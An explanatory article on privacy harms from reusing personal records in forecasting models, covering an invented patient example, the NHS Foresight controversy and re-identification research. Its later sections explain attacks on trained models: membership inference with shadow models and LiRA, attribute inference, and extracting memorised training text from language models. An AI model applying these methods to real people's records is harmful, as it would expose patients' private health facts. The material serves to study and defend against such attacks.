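# Privacy harms from reusing personal data in forecasting models

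## What it means to reuse personal records in a forecasting model

Hospitals, schools, benefit offices and companies keep records about the people they serve. These records are individual-level data, meaning that each person has a separate entry, whereas a published statistic gives only a total or an average for a group. An organisation that holds such records can use them to build or run a forecasting model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates an unknown or future fact about a person or group from known data. For example, a hospital may want to predict which patients will come back as emergencies, and a university may want to predict which students will drop out. This is called secondary use if the organisation collected the records for some other purpose, such as treating the patients or teaching the students. Secondary use can harm the people in the records,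 and sometimes people who are not in them.

Organisations that want to forecast behaviour or profile customers often reuse personal data they already hold, and rarely collect it specifically to train machine-learning systems, according to Funta and Kohlenz in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, mention speech recordings from voice-operated devices, which developers can use to train algorithms that predict something about the speaker's health. An early warning of illness could greatly help the speaker, but someone who may only have asked the device to play a song has then had medical information inferred about them.

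### The path of one appointment

Marta, an invented patient, is 58, has diabetes and misses a check-up in March. The clinic's receptionist enters her patient number, date of birth, postcode, the date of the check-up and a code for "did not attend". The clinic collects this information because it has to offer her another appointment.

Some months later, the regional health authority joins the clinic's entries to pharmacy and hospital records. This step, called linkage, relies on an identifier that the files share, such as the patient number, or, if there is none, on a combination of details such as name, date of birth and postcode. A missed check-up reveals little about Marta on its own, but together with an uncollected insulin prescription it begins to show how she is coping. Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, calls this the aggregation effect, in which many small pieces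 of data reveal far more together than each would separately.

Training comes next. The authority's analysts take the linked records of 10,000 patients from an earlier year, so that they already know what happened to each of them afterwards. They choose the features, which are the known facts that go into the model, and the label, which is the fact the model is meant to estimate. Here the features are whether a patient missed two or more appointments and whether the patient left a prescription uncollected. The label is an emergency admission within the following twelve months. The records that hold both are the training data. Suppose the counts come out like this:

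| Patients in the training data | Number | Had an emergency admission | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fewer than two appointments | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| Missed two or more, collected every prescription | 1,500 | 200 | 13% |
| Missed two or more, left a prescription uncollected | 500 | 200 | 40% |

This table is already a crude forecasting model. The analysts find the row that fits a new patient and read off the share. With hundreds of features, most rows would be empty, so working models use a formula instead. Training sets a weight for each feature, and the model adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The logic is much the same. Solove describes this kind of model as matching one person's profile against those of a great many others.

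Scoring means using the finished model on current patients. A score is the number a model gives a person, usually an estimated probability or a rank. By now Marta has missed a second appointment and not picked up a prescription, so she gets a score of 40%. The score is inferred data, because Marta didn't supply it and no doctor observed it. It is based on what happened to 500 other people.

In the last step, the authority decides to act on patients who score above a threshold. In the training year, a threshold of 30% would have picked out 500 patients, of whom 200 went on to have an emergency admission and 300 did not. It would have missed 600 of the 800 patients who had one. A threshold of 10% would have found 400 of the 800, but it would also have picked out 1,600 people who stayed out of hospital. Which threshold is better depends on how the scores are used, even though Marta's record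 and score are the same for every use. If a nurse telephones the patients above the threshold, 1,600 unnecessary calls do little harm. If an insurer obtains the scores and raises premiums, 300 people would pay more even at the 30% threshold, without ever having the emergency that was forecast.

She would also find the score hard to dispute. *The Prediction Society* (Matsumi and Solove, 2025) argues that forecasts differ from other inferences because nobody can check them until the event has or has not occurred, so a person cannot prove a forecast false when it matters. Acting on a forecast can then make it impossible to tell whether it was right. If the nurse calls and Marta stays well, the call may have worked or the emergency may never have been coming. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts, as it would if the higher premium led Marta to give up her insurance and put off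 treatment until she needed an ambulance.

### Whose records and whose scores

A forecasting model may score the same people whose records trained it or entirely different people, and the risks differ between the two cases.

An organisation that trains a forecasting model on old records exposes the people in them to privacy risks. More people handle their linked files, which are stored in more places, and an outsider can sometimes recover traces of individual records from the finished model. Those exposed include people the model may never score, such as a patient who moved abroad years ago.

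An organisation can also feed old records into a model to score the people the records describe. The model doesn't have to be trained on their data. The health authority could buy a model built in another country and run Marta's appointments through it. The main danger is that a decision based on the score could harm Marta herself.

Ordinary ideas about consent fit worst when a model is trained on some people and applied to others. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a supermarket that learns, from customers who agreed to data collection, that 90% of the women who buy certain products will give birth within two months. The supermarket can now draw the same conclusion about Alice, who did not agree. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that an agreement causes to someone outside it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in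 *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, worry about a medical version, in which insurers and employers use models trained on patients' data to set risk scores or screen applicants. On their project's website, they imagine a model that detects depression from speech, trained on psychiatric patients who volunteered to help improve diagnosis. If an employer ran that model on recorded job interviews, it would harm applicants who were never asked for their consent, while the volunteers might suffer nothing.

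Specialists disagree about whether to call this a privacy matter. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports on a panel of thirteen experts on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. Eleven of them agreed that a dataset can meaningfully disclose facts only about the people in it, and that objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework. This is a sensible rule for measuring how much a dataset leaks, since a true generalisation about diabetes would hold whether or not Marta's record was in the file. But it offers little protection to the job applicant. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) show this in *What's Privacy Good for?* using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. A hiring model trained under that limit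 protects the people in its training data, but an employer can still use it to uncover candidates' secrets.

One project often does all of this. The authority trains its model on Marta's records from last year, uses it to score her this year, and later lends it to a neighbouring region whose patients don't know the model exists.

### Disclosure, persecution and exclusion

Disclosure means that a fact becomes known against a person's wishes, whether through a leak or a correct guess. For example, Marta's employer might learn that she has diabetes. Persecution means that a state or a group uses data to find or punish people. If Marta had no residence permit and the immigration police obtained the clinic's list, they could learn from the entry for her next appointment when and where to find her. Exclusion means losing a service, a lower price, a job or a benefit, as when the insurer charges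 Marta more or turns her away.

Exclusion can happen without disclosure, because a computer can turn a score into a refusal letter without anyone learning anything about Marta. The score doesn't have to be right, either. Solove notes that a mistaken inference may lead to a misguided decision about someone, and that an accurate one may expose too much of their private life.

Legal scholars have sorted this ground in several ways. Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, set out to list privacy problems concretely, and the list has sixteen entries in four groups: the collection of information, its processing, its dissemination, and invasions of people's private lives. Secondary use is one of the processing problems. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* defines it as reuse without the person's consent, which is narrower than the plain meaning of use for another purpose, since a patient may well agree to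 a new use. (The taxonomy also has an entry named "exclusion", but there the word refers to keeping people from knowing or influencing how others use their information.)

*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) defines a problem as any undesirable state of affairs, and a harm as something that leaves a person or society worse off than before. It distinguishes physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Persecution can cause physical harm, exclusion mostly causes economic and discrimination harms, and disclosure tends to damage reputation, peace of mind and relationships. Autonomy harms are harder to separate from problems because they include "thwarted expectations". By that standard, an organisation that breaks its word about how it will use data has already harmed people, even if nothing further happens to them.

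American courts have mostly refused to go that far. When Chase Manhattan Bank sold customers' data in breach of its own privacy policy, a New York court found no actual harm because the customers had merely received offers that they "were free to decline". The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked people in their credit files as potential terrorists. The Court held that most of the 8,185 class members had suffered no concrete injury because the company had not passed their reports to other businesses. Citron and Solove compare this to denying that a cancer does harm until it spreads. By the Court's reasoning, a false score in Marta's file would not be a concrete injury until someone else received it.

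In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), Calo calls a privacy harm "objective" when someone uses information about a person against that person in an unanticipated or coerced way. This definition fits the scoring of patients rather well, and the insurer's use of Marta's missed appointments would qualify.

Scholars agree less on whether exclusion by score is a privacy harm at all. Angel and Calo argued in 2024 that Solove's approach has no clear boundary, and noted that scholars had only recently begun to call information-based discrimination a privacy harm. On their view, a sceptical court may then give the injury less weight because it has been mislabelled. Solove (2026) replies in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that narrow definitions do more damage, because courts and legislators overlook whatever falls outside them. Solove seems to be right about reused records, at least in practice,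 because transferring a single file can lead to disclosure, persecution or exclusion depending on who receives it.

Some evidence suggests that the people affected see it that way too. Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 college and university students about algorithms that infer personal data to pick the best job candidate or predict who will drop out of a course. For demographic or personality data, the students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but they were much less inclined to regard such data as inherently private. The survey measured what students fear, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened to them.

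### Function creep and the two safeguards

Organisations rarely plan to turn a booking system into a tool for pricing insurance. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, gives the example of a system for controlling entry to company grounds that becomes a way to track attendance, and then to check whether workers are wearing face masks. This is usually called function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a shift in what a data-processing system is properly there to do, a shift that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each extension looks like a small step in the same direction, so nobody stops to object, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing from what it did at the start. Koops also argues that people use the pejorative "creep" rather than "innovation" to make the change visible and call for a debate that had not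 happened because each step was small.

Data protection law has two main safeguards against this drift. Purpose limitation bars an organisation that collects data for a stated purpose from using it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation allows an organisation to collect and use only the personal data its purpose requires. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that this forbids gathering as much as possible in case it proves useful later. Both rules are hard to reconcile with machine learning, which is attractive because it finds patterns nobody had thought to look for. Both can also fail to cover inferred data. Solove warns that if an organisation can generate new facts about Marta from the little it holds, limits on what it may collect become "somewhat illusory".

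## How records are moved to a new use: the case of NHS patient data

In May 2025, researchers in England announced that they were training a forecasting model called Foresight on the health records of about 57 million people. Some of the records came from family doctors, who had been sending them to the National Health Service (NHS) since 2020 for work on Covid-19. Doctors' representatives said nobody had told them about the model. They complained about how the records had reached it, but did not allege a leak. The NHS suspended the project within a month.

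### A dataset for the pandemic

Each general practice (family doctor's surgery) in England controls its own patients' records. The partners who run the practice decide what to share and are legally responsible for those decisions, as Ali explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026). Early in the pandemic, practices faced intense demand for these records from government and researchers. The NHS's data agency, now part of NHS England, proposed replacing the separate requests with one national collection. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' trade union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners backed the plan on 15 April 2020 as "a tactical solution" for the emergency, according to NHS England (2026).

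NHS England still collects the pandemic GP dataset every month. It receives each patient's NHS number, name, address, date of birth and ethnicity, along with coded entries (standard numbers that stand for medical terms) for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and vaccinations. Until 2026, NHS England could use and share the dataset only for Covid-19 purposes. These were broad from the start, and included planning the recovery of health services and studying how the pandemic had indirectly changed people's access to care. NHS England also promises to consult the BMA and the RCGP on every request for the data that reaches its access service.

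The government tried to set up a similar collection for general planning and research in 2021, but the plan collapsed within weeks, as the campaign group medConfidential recounts in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). Researchers who wanted national GP data therefore had good reason to frame their question as about Covid.

### One approval, many projects

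Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charitable company that promotes research on health records, obtained the pandemic data for a consortium of universities studying Covid and heart disease. According to medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, NHS England's public register shows a single project with 49 linked datasets and no permission to sub-license them. In practice, many other projects ran under this one. Researchers in the consortium sent proposals to a board at HDR UK's British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which approved or rejected them within a month on average. medConfidential counts more than 100 projects that went through this board without review by NHS England's independent advisers, though it accepts that some of the early ones were entirely proper.

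Foresight, one of these sub-projects, began in 2023. When the doctors complained, NHS England replied that a panel of GP representatives had reviewed the data sharing agreement, according to *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), from the trade news site Digital Health. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found that the panel had discussed the umbrella project in June 2020 and July 2021, but found no mention of Foresight. Both accounts can be true, because the panel reviewed an agreement about Covid and heart disease two years before anyone used it to train a general forecasting model. Foresight did not trigger a new request that would have required NHS England to consult the panel again. This is close to what Koops means by function creep, since no single step looked like a change of purpose.

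### Predicting the next medical event

Foresight works like the language models behind chatbots, but predicts medical events instead of words. For the first version, described in *Foresight* (2022), software converted the text of hospital documents into standard codes, and the model forecast which codes would come next. It was trained on the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London, according to slides by one of the developers (Ellershaw, 2025, *Foresight*). The national version left out doctors' notes and used codes from eight datasets, including GP records, hospital admissions and vaccinations.

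The developers first turn each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, the units that the model reads. Some tokens record fixed facts about the patient, such as sex. Others record the calendar year and the patient's age as it changes, and the rest represent medical events in the order they happened. An invented example is "woman, 58, 2021, type 2 diabetes, metformin prescription, eye examination". The vocabulary has about 40,000 tokens.

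In training, the model receives the beginning of a history and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the model's 243 million weights to raise the probability of the event that did come next, and repeats this along every history. The goal is to maximize the sum of log P(event | all earlier events) over all patients. Ellershaw reports that training took four days on eight graphics processors. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the number of events at over 10 billion, dated between November 2018 and December 2023.

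The developers make a forecast by using the finished model to simulate a patient's future many times. In each simulation, the model draws the next event at random, with more likely events drawn more often, adds it to the patient's history and draws again. If 120 out of 1,000 simulations include a heart attack within a year, the patient's score for a heart attack is 12%.

The imaginary model that scored Marta had one label, an emergency admission. Foresight uses every event in turn as the label, so it can forecast a stroke, a pregnancy or a psychiatric admission. Nobody can tell from the model itself what purpose it serves, so the Covid restriction depended entirely on what the researchers chose to do with it. Ellershaw describes two tests, each on about 1,500 diseases. One covered the 30 days after a Covid infection, which is plainly pandemic research. The other covered all of 2023. The team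 counted this as research on the pandemic's direct and indirect effects, but it is hard to see how it differs from forecasting illness in general.

### The case for using everyone's records

The researchers' best argument for using so many records is that smaller samples include few people with rare diseases. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 would affect about 570 people in a dataset of 57 million, but only about four in a sample of 400,000. Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the project, argues in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) that a model can serve all patients only if it is trained on all kinds of patients, including the minorities whom research often leaves out. Asking for consent would shrink the dataset and skew it, because people who volunteer for studies differ from those who don't.

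Reusing GP records has already proved valuable. In 2020, Williamson and colleagues studied 17 million adults in England and 10,926 deaths linked to Covid using OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers analyse records where they are already stored. They showed early in the pandemic how much the risk of death rose with age, deprivation and diabetes, and that it was higher for Black and South Asian people even after adjusting for other illnesses. No survey could have produced these findings so quickly. HDR UK (2026) also points out that many diseases first appear in GP records, long before a patient reaches hospital.

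It is less clear whether a forecasting model needs the entire population's records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) supports the case for large datasets, and lists earlier models trained on between 1.6 million and 55 million patients. Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, in *SurvivEHR*, trained a similar model on the GP records of 23 million people in the UK. Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, used far fewer people. They trained a model to forecast more than 1,000 diseases using data from about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running health study, and then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly between 40 and 69 when they joined and are healthier than average, so the model provides little evidence about children or very rare conditions. For common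 diseases, though, it weakens the claim that a useful model needs everyone's records.

Foresight's benefits for rare diseases and minorities are still a reasonable hope, with no published accuracy figures to support them. In August 2026 the team published a preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. According to passages quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the researchers had trained several versions and run first evaluations when they lost access to the data, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure research environment. NHS England made a stronger claim, writing that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

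The researchers are on firmer ground about security. They worked inside NHS England's secure research environment, and the data and the model both stayed there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power without access to either. NHS staff check any result before it leaves, to make sure that nobody could use it to identify a patient. Even medConfidential says that the model sits in a locked folder under NHS England's control. (Whether a trained model itself contains traces of patients' records is a separate problem.)

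### Purpose, approval and opt-outs

The BMA and the RCGP emailed NHS England on 29 May 2025, three weeks after the announcement. They asked it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer carried out a review. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether the project had followed the right processes, a narrower charge than saying it broke the law. RCGP (2025) argued that the benefits of medical AI will also suffer if patients cannot trust that their data will stay within the use they agreed to. Mistrust does sometimes lead patients to withhold their data. About 60,000 more patients opted out of NHS data sharing over four months in 2026, and a minister blamed mistrust of the software company Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026).

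Opting out could have kept only some of a patient's records out of Foresight. Patients in England can object in two ways. A Type 1 objection tells the GP practice not to share identifiable records for purposes other than the patient's care. NHS England could legally have overridden these objections for the pandemic dataset, but it agreed with doctors' bodies to respect them. The national data opt-out covers research and planning across the health service. It did not stop practices from sending the data, and NHS England says it generally does not apply to later uses for Covid either. Someone with a Type 1 objection could therefore still be in the hospital and vaccination data, as ZME Science noted, and someone with only the national opt-out could be in all of the data.

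medConfidential accepts that setting aside the national opt-out was legitimate for pandemic work. The exception was only as good as the Covid label, however. If Foresight was really a general forecasting project, NHS England had ignored the wishes of people who had explicitly asked to be left out of such research.

The official response suggests that the approval route was a weakness. In June 2025, NHS England stopped HDR UK's board from approving projects and sent the pending ones to its own Advisory Group for Data. The group declined to support most of them, according to minutes that medConfidential cites. It later considered eight revised projects and advised NHS England to check that any future changes stayed within the Covid rules. This shows that the board had been applying a looser standard than NHS England applied elsewhere. It does not prove that Foresight, which was never submitted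 to the group, would have failed the same review.

Information about the ICO's decision comes mainly from its critics. medConfidential reports that the regulator accepted Foresight as a Covid project and decided that NHS England was the data controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data is used. HDR UK had said that it made no decisions about access, so the complaint against it no longer applied, even though the regulator found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The investigation report does not appear to be public, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

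medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the regulator, because it directs people who want the data to HDR UK's centre and credits one author with having "coordinated approvals". That wording is ambiguous, since someone who coordinates approvals may only be passing forms to whoever decides. The original announcement is harder to explain away. King's College London wrote that the researchers had gone through approval processes "with the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre", and quoted a member of the public who had helped to review and approve the project.

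### Why coded records can still identify people

The science secretary, Peter Kyle, described the NHS data behind Foresight as "anonymised". The researchers called it "de-identified", and medConfidential calls it pseudonymised, which is the most exact of the three. Pseudonymised data is individual-level data in which codes replace names and numbers, so that each person's records stay linked together. Forecasting requires those links, because a model cannot learn what follows a diabetes diagnosis unless it can see the same patient's later records. (Whether such data still counts as personal in law is a separate question.)

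medConfidential illustrates the problem with dates of childbirth. Removing a child's date of birth from the mother's file does not help if the file still shows when she was in the maternity ward. Roughly 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day. Suppose that all of them went on to have two more children, and that each gap between births was equally likely to be any length up to four years, or about 1,460 days. Only about one of the others would share a given mother's second date, and the chance that anyone shared all three would be less than one in a thousand. Her relatives know the three dates, and so does anyone who has seen her birthday posts. A person with access to the data could use them to find her code, and would then see every other diagnosis attached to it, perhaps including an abortion or a psychiatric admission that she has told nobody about.

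Latanya Sweeney showed in the 1990s that this kind of matching works on real records. Massachusetts had released hospital data on state employees without their names, but with their date of birth, sex and postcode. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in the right postcode area. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of date of birth, sex and postcode. Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 63%, which is still a majority.

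People can be re-identified even in a dataset that covers only a sample of the population, according to *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019). Organisations that release such data often argue that a match proves little, because someone outside the sample might fit the description equally well. The researchers built a statistical model that estimates, from a sample, how likely a matching record is to belong to the right person. They estimated that 15 demographic facts would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Few attackers know 15 such facts about a stranger, so the figure describes how distinctive people are more than how often anyone will find them. The argument about samples doesn't apply to Foresight, because its dataset covers nearly everyone in England.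 If only one record there fits a description, it almost certainly belongs to the person the searcher has in mind.

A medical history is even more like a trail of places and times than a list of demographic facts. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to pick out 95% of them. Each hospital visit also has a place and a time. According to ZME Science, Rocher has said of Foresight that the richness that makes such data valuable also makes it very hard to anonymise, and that models trained on it should stay under strict NHS control.

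Matching records to people used to require structured tables or a lot of an investigator's time. Language models have removed much of that effort for written text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to link pseudonymous online accounts to the people behind them. Their system found up to 68% of the correct matches, and nine out of ten matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none. These figures do not carry over directly to clinical notes, because doctors describe patients differently from how people reveal themselves in forum posts. But the Foresight team hopes to add clinicians' notes to its training data, and a note may mention a patient's job, family quarrel or car accident in words that coded records would not contain.

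Identifying patients this way requires access to the records, so the secure environment, which keeps outsiders away from the data, matters more than the removal of names. However, the environment cannot stop an approved researcher from recognising a neighbour, and it offers no protection once an organisation lets copies leave it.

### Consent, government demand and sale

The government chose consent over the umbrella route for the next use of the pandemic dataset. In November 2025, health officials were planning to open the data to research unrelated to Covid. Doctors' representatives objected that repurposing it without asking patients could damage fragile trust, and the government answered that it would share records only with patients' explicit consent (Digital Health, *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*, 2025). The legal direction followed in February 2026. It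 covers participants in three large research programmes, UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, who have already agreed to share their data, according to HDR UK.

*GP data for Consented Research Service* openly describes this as a new purpose for data NHS England already collects. medConfidential believes the direction breaks the original promise. That is fair if the promise is judged by its words, "Covid only", but the direction allows sharing only the records of people in the three programmes, and it would not authorise another Foresight trained on the whole population. It also requires independent advice on each request for access, which Foresight never had.

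This route is limited by how much a person can agree to in advance. Most participants in UK Biobank joined between 2006 and 2010 and gave broad consent, which permits health research in general rather than listed projects. They could not have pictured a model that writes out possible medical futures. Consent also does not keep data safe by itself. medConfidential says that copies of UK Biobank's data have leaked online, and that UK Biobank's supposedly secure platform had a function for downloading everything. Still, volunteers knew they were taking part in research, and they can leave the study if they dislike what it becomes.

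People have much less choice when a government demands records from whoever holds them. In 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management moved to collect medical claims on more than 8 million people from the insurers that cover government workers, pensioners and their families. A claim normally lists the patient's diagnosis and treatment, which patients disclose so that the insurer will pay the bill. The agency has a legitimate interest in what the health plans cost, but it also sets personnel policy for the government, which employs many of these people. Data used to predict next year's spending could also show which workers are pregnant, depressed or expensive to insure.

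Records can also pass to a new owner when the company holding them runs out of money. 23andMe, an American company that sold DNA tests to some 15 million people, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had told customers in its privacy policy that it might transfer their data in a bankruptcy sale. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million offer and planned to use the data for drug discovery. More than two dozen states went to court, arguing that 23andMe could not sell genetic data without each customer's explicit consent. A non-profit organisation led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, eventually bought it for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data, an option not open to relatives who share much of their DNA but had no account.

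## What a trained model reveals about the people in its training data

When a hospital releases a model trained on patient records, an outsider can sometimes use the model to find out whose records the hospital used or what was in them. This can happen even if the hospital keeps the records private and the released file contains only the model's weights, with no names or diagnoses. How often such attempts succeed depends on how the developers trained the model and how much the outsider already knows.

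### Why a model can retain individual records

The health authority's table of 10,000 patients reveals very little about any of them, because even its smallest row is an average over 500 people. If the analysts split the rows further by age, postcode and a list of twenty diagnoses, many rows would contain a single patient, and the share of emergency admissions in those rows would be either 0% or 100%. If Marta were alone in her row, the model's forecast for a person like her would show whether she had an emergency admission.

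This is an extreme case of overfitting, which means that a model fits accidental details of its training data as well as the general pattern, so it performs better on those records than on new ones. Models that store weights instead of rows can overfit too. A large neural network can even learn randomly assigned labels. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how this gap in performance helps an attacker tell training records from others.

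Rare cases are a problem even in a well-trained model. If only one patient in the data has a certain disease, the model can learn what follows it only from that patient. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that a model may have to memorise some records to be as accurate as possible.

Repeating a text during training makes it easier to detect that the text was in the training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a collection of web texts, using each text once. They then trained a second model of the same design on half of the texts, using each one twice. They measured how well an attack could pick out the training texts by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random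 training text above a random outside one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second.

Deleting exact duplicates from the training data only partly solves the problem of memorisation. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual clean-up methods leave near-copies in place. Hospital notes contain many near-copies because doctors often paste in the previous day's note and change a few lines.

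### Finding out who was in the data

In membership inference, the attacker already has all or most of a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker enters the record into the model and looks at the probabilities it returns. If the model gives a 97% probability to what happened to this person, but only about 60% to what happened to similar people, the record was probably in the training data.

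Learning that someone's records were used to train a model is often harmless. Foresight's developers used the records of nearly everyone in England, so learning that a particular patient was among them would reveal almost nothing. But if developers train a model only on the patients of an HIV clinic, anyone in the training data almost certainly has HIV. An attacker with the clinic's own file would already know that, so the risk comes from people who hold overlapping records from elsewhere, such as a company doctor with several years of an employee's routine blood tests.

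Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can infer whether a record was in a model's training data without seeing inside the model. They built "shadow models", which imitate the target and learn from similar data. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train another model to recognise how the answers for those records differ from the answers for others. They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 records of retail purchases. The median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was over 70% for models built from Texas hospital records. The services ran on their default settings and did not warn customers about overfitting.

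Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of attacks that try to determine whether someone's data was used to train a model. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can reliably expose anyone. The researchers also tested a simple attack on an image-recognition model, which was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training images, it was right only 48% of the time.

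They therefore proposed measuring the share of real members an attack finds (the true positive rate) when its threshold is set to wrongly flag very few outsiders, say 0.1% of them (the false positive rate). They also designed a stronger attack, LiRA, which trains many shadow models with the target record and many without it. Each group gives a bell curve of how confident its models are about that record, and the attacker checks which curve better fits the real model's confidence. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. The measure is now standard. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that it suits the European legal test of whether anyone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out, which is relevant to whether a model is itself personal data.

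LiRA is much less effective against carefully trained models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained models in three ways to sort small photographs into ten classes, then attacked them with LiRA. The table applies their results to a hypothetical attacker who has records on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the HIV clinic's training data, and who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%.

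| Training method | Share of members found | Patients flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 10.3% | 103 | 99 | 51% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 27 | 99 | 22% |
| With those measures, starting from a model already trained on other images | 0.5% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Even in the last row, a flag would raise the probability that someone was in the training data from 1% to 5%. An attacker could also set a stricter threshold to flag fewer people with more confidence. Jebreel and Sánchez tried this on the models in the second row, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% and assuming that 1% of candidates were members. On average, about two-thirds of the flags were correct, though this varied widely between models.

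The better training did not reduce accuracy here. The models in the last row were the most accurate, at 97.0% on new images compared with 93.6% for those in the first row. On shopping records, which are more like Marta's, measures against overfitting cut the share of members found from 4.5% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

### Filling in a missing fact

In attribute reconstruction, an attacker knows some facts about a person and something about the outcome the model forecasts. To infer a missing fact, the attacker tries each possible value and sees which one makes the model's output best fit what they know about the outcome.

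In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) inferred patients' genetic variants using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on a gene called VKORC1, which comes in three combinations of variants: G/G, A/G and A/A. Suppose the model recommends 5 mg a day for a woman of Marta's age and weight with G/G, 4 mg with A/G and 3 mg with A/A. If the attacker knows that Marta's dose settled at 3 mg, A/A is the natural guess. The attack also accounts for how common each combination is and how often the model is wrong, because a patient may be more likely to have a common combination and an unusual dose for it than to have a rare combination.

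The attack guessed the combination of genetic variants correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for someone who knew only how common each combination was. Little of this improvement came from a leak about the patients in the training data, since the attack was only about 4% more accurate for those 2,644 patients than for others. The rest came from the fact that people with some variants need less warfarin, which would help an attacker with any patient whose dose they knew. Shokri and colleagues argue that no developer of an accurate model can prevent inferences of this kind.

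Later research has mostly confirmed that the real leak is small. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared such attacks with imputation, a statistical technique for filling gaps in data from known patterns. Attackers who could only query a model rarely learned anything they could not have worked out without it. Attackers who could inspect the model's weights reliably identified some people with the sensitive value whom imputation would have missed. Publishing a model's weights therefore calls for more caution than letting people query it.

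The comparison assumes that an attacker has good data about the relevant population. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) found that attackers with less suitable data did better by querying the model, at least for the groups most vulnerable to the attack. Imputation, a routine step in medical research, also keeps improving, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of reconstruction attacks, points out that any better method of filling gaps in data can also be used as a better attack.

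### Getting a model to repeat its training text

Language models can leak whole passages of their training data. In training-data extraction, an attacker gives a model the start of a text, such as the opening of a medical note, and the model continues it with words from its training data. The attacker may learn facts that nobody outside the hospital knew.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested this on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They used the records to further train existing language models in diagnosis. After this training, the first diagnosis suggested by one of the models, a version of Llama 3, was correct for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

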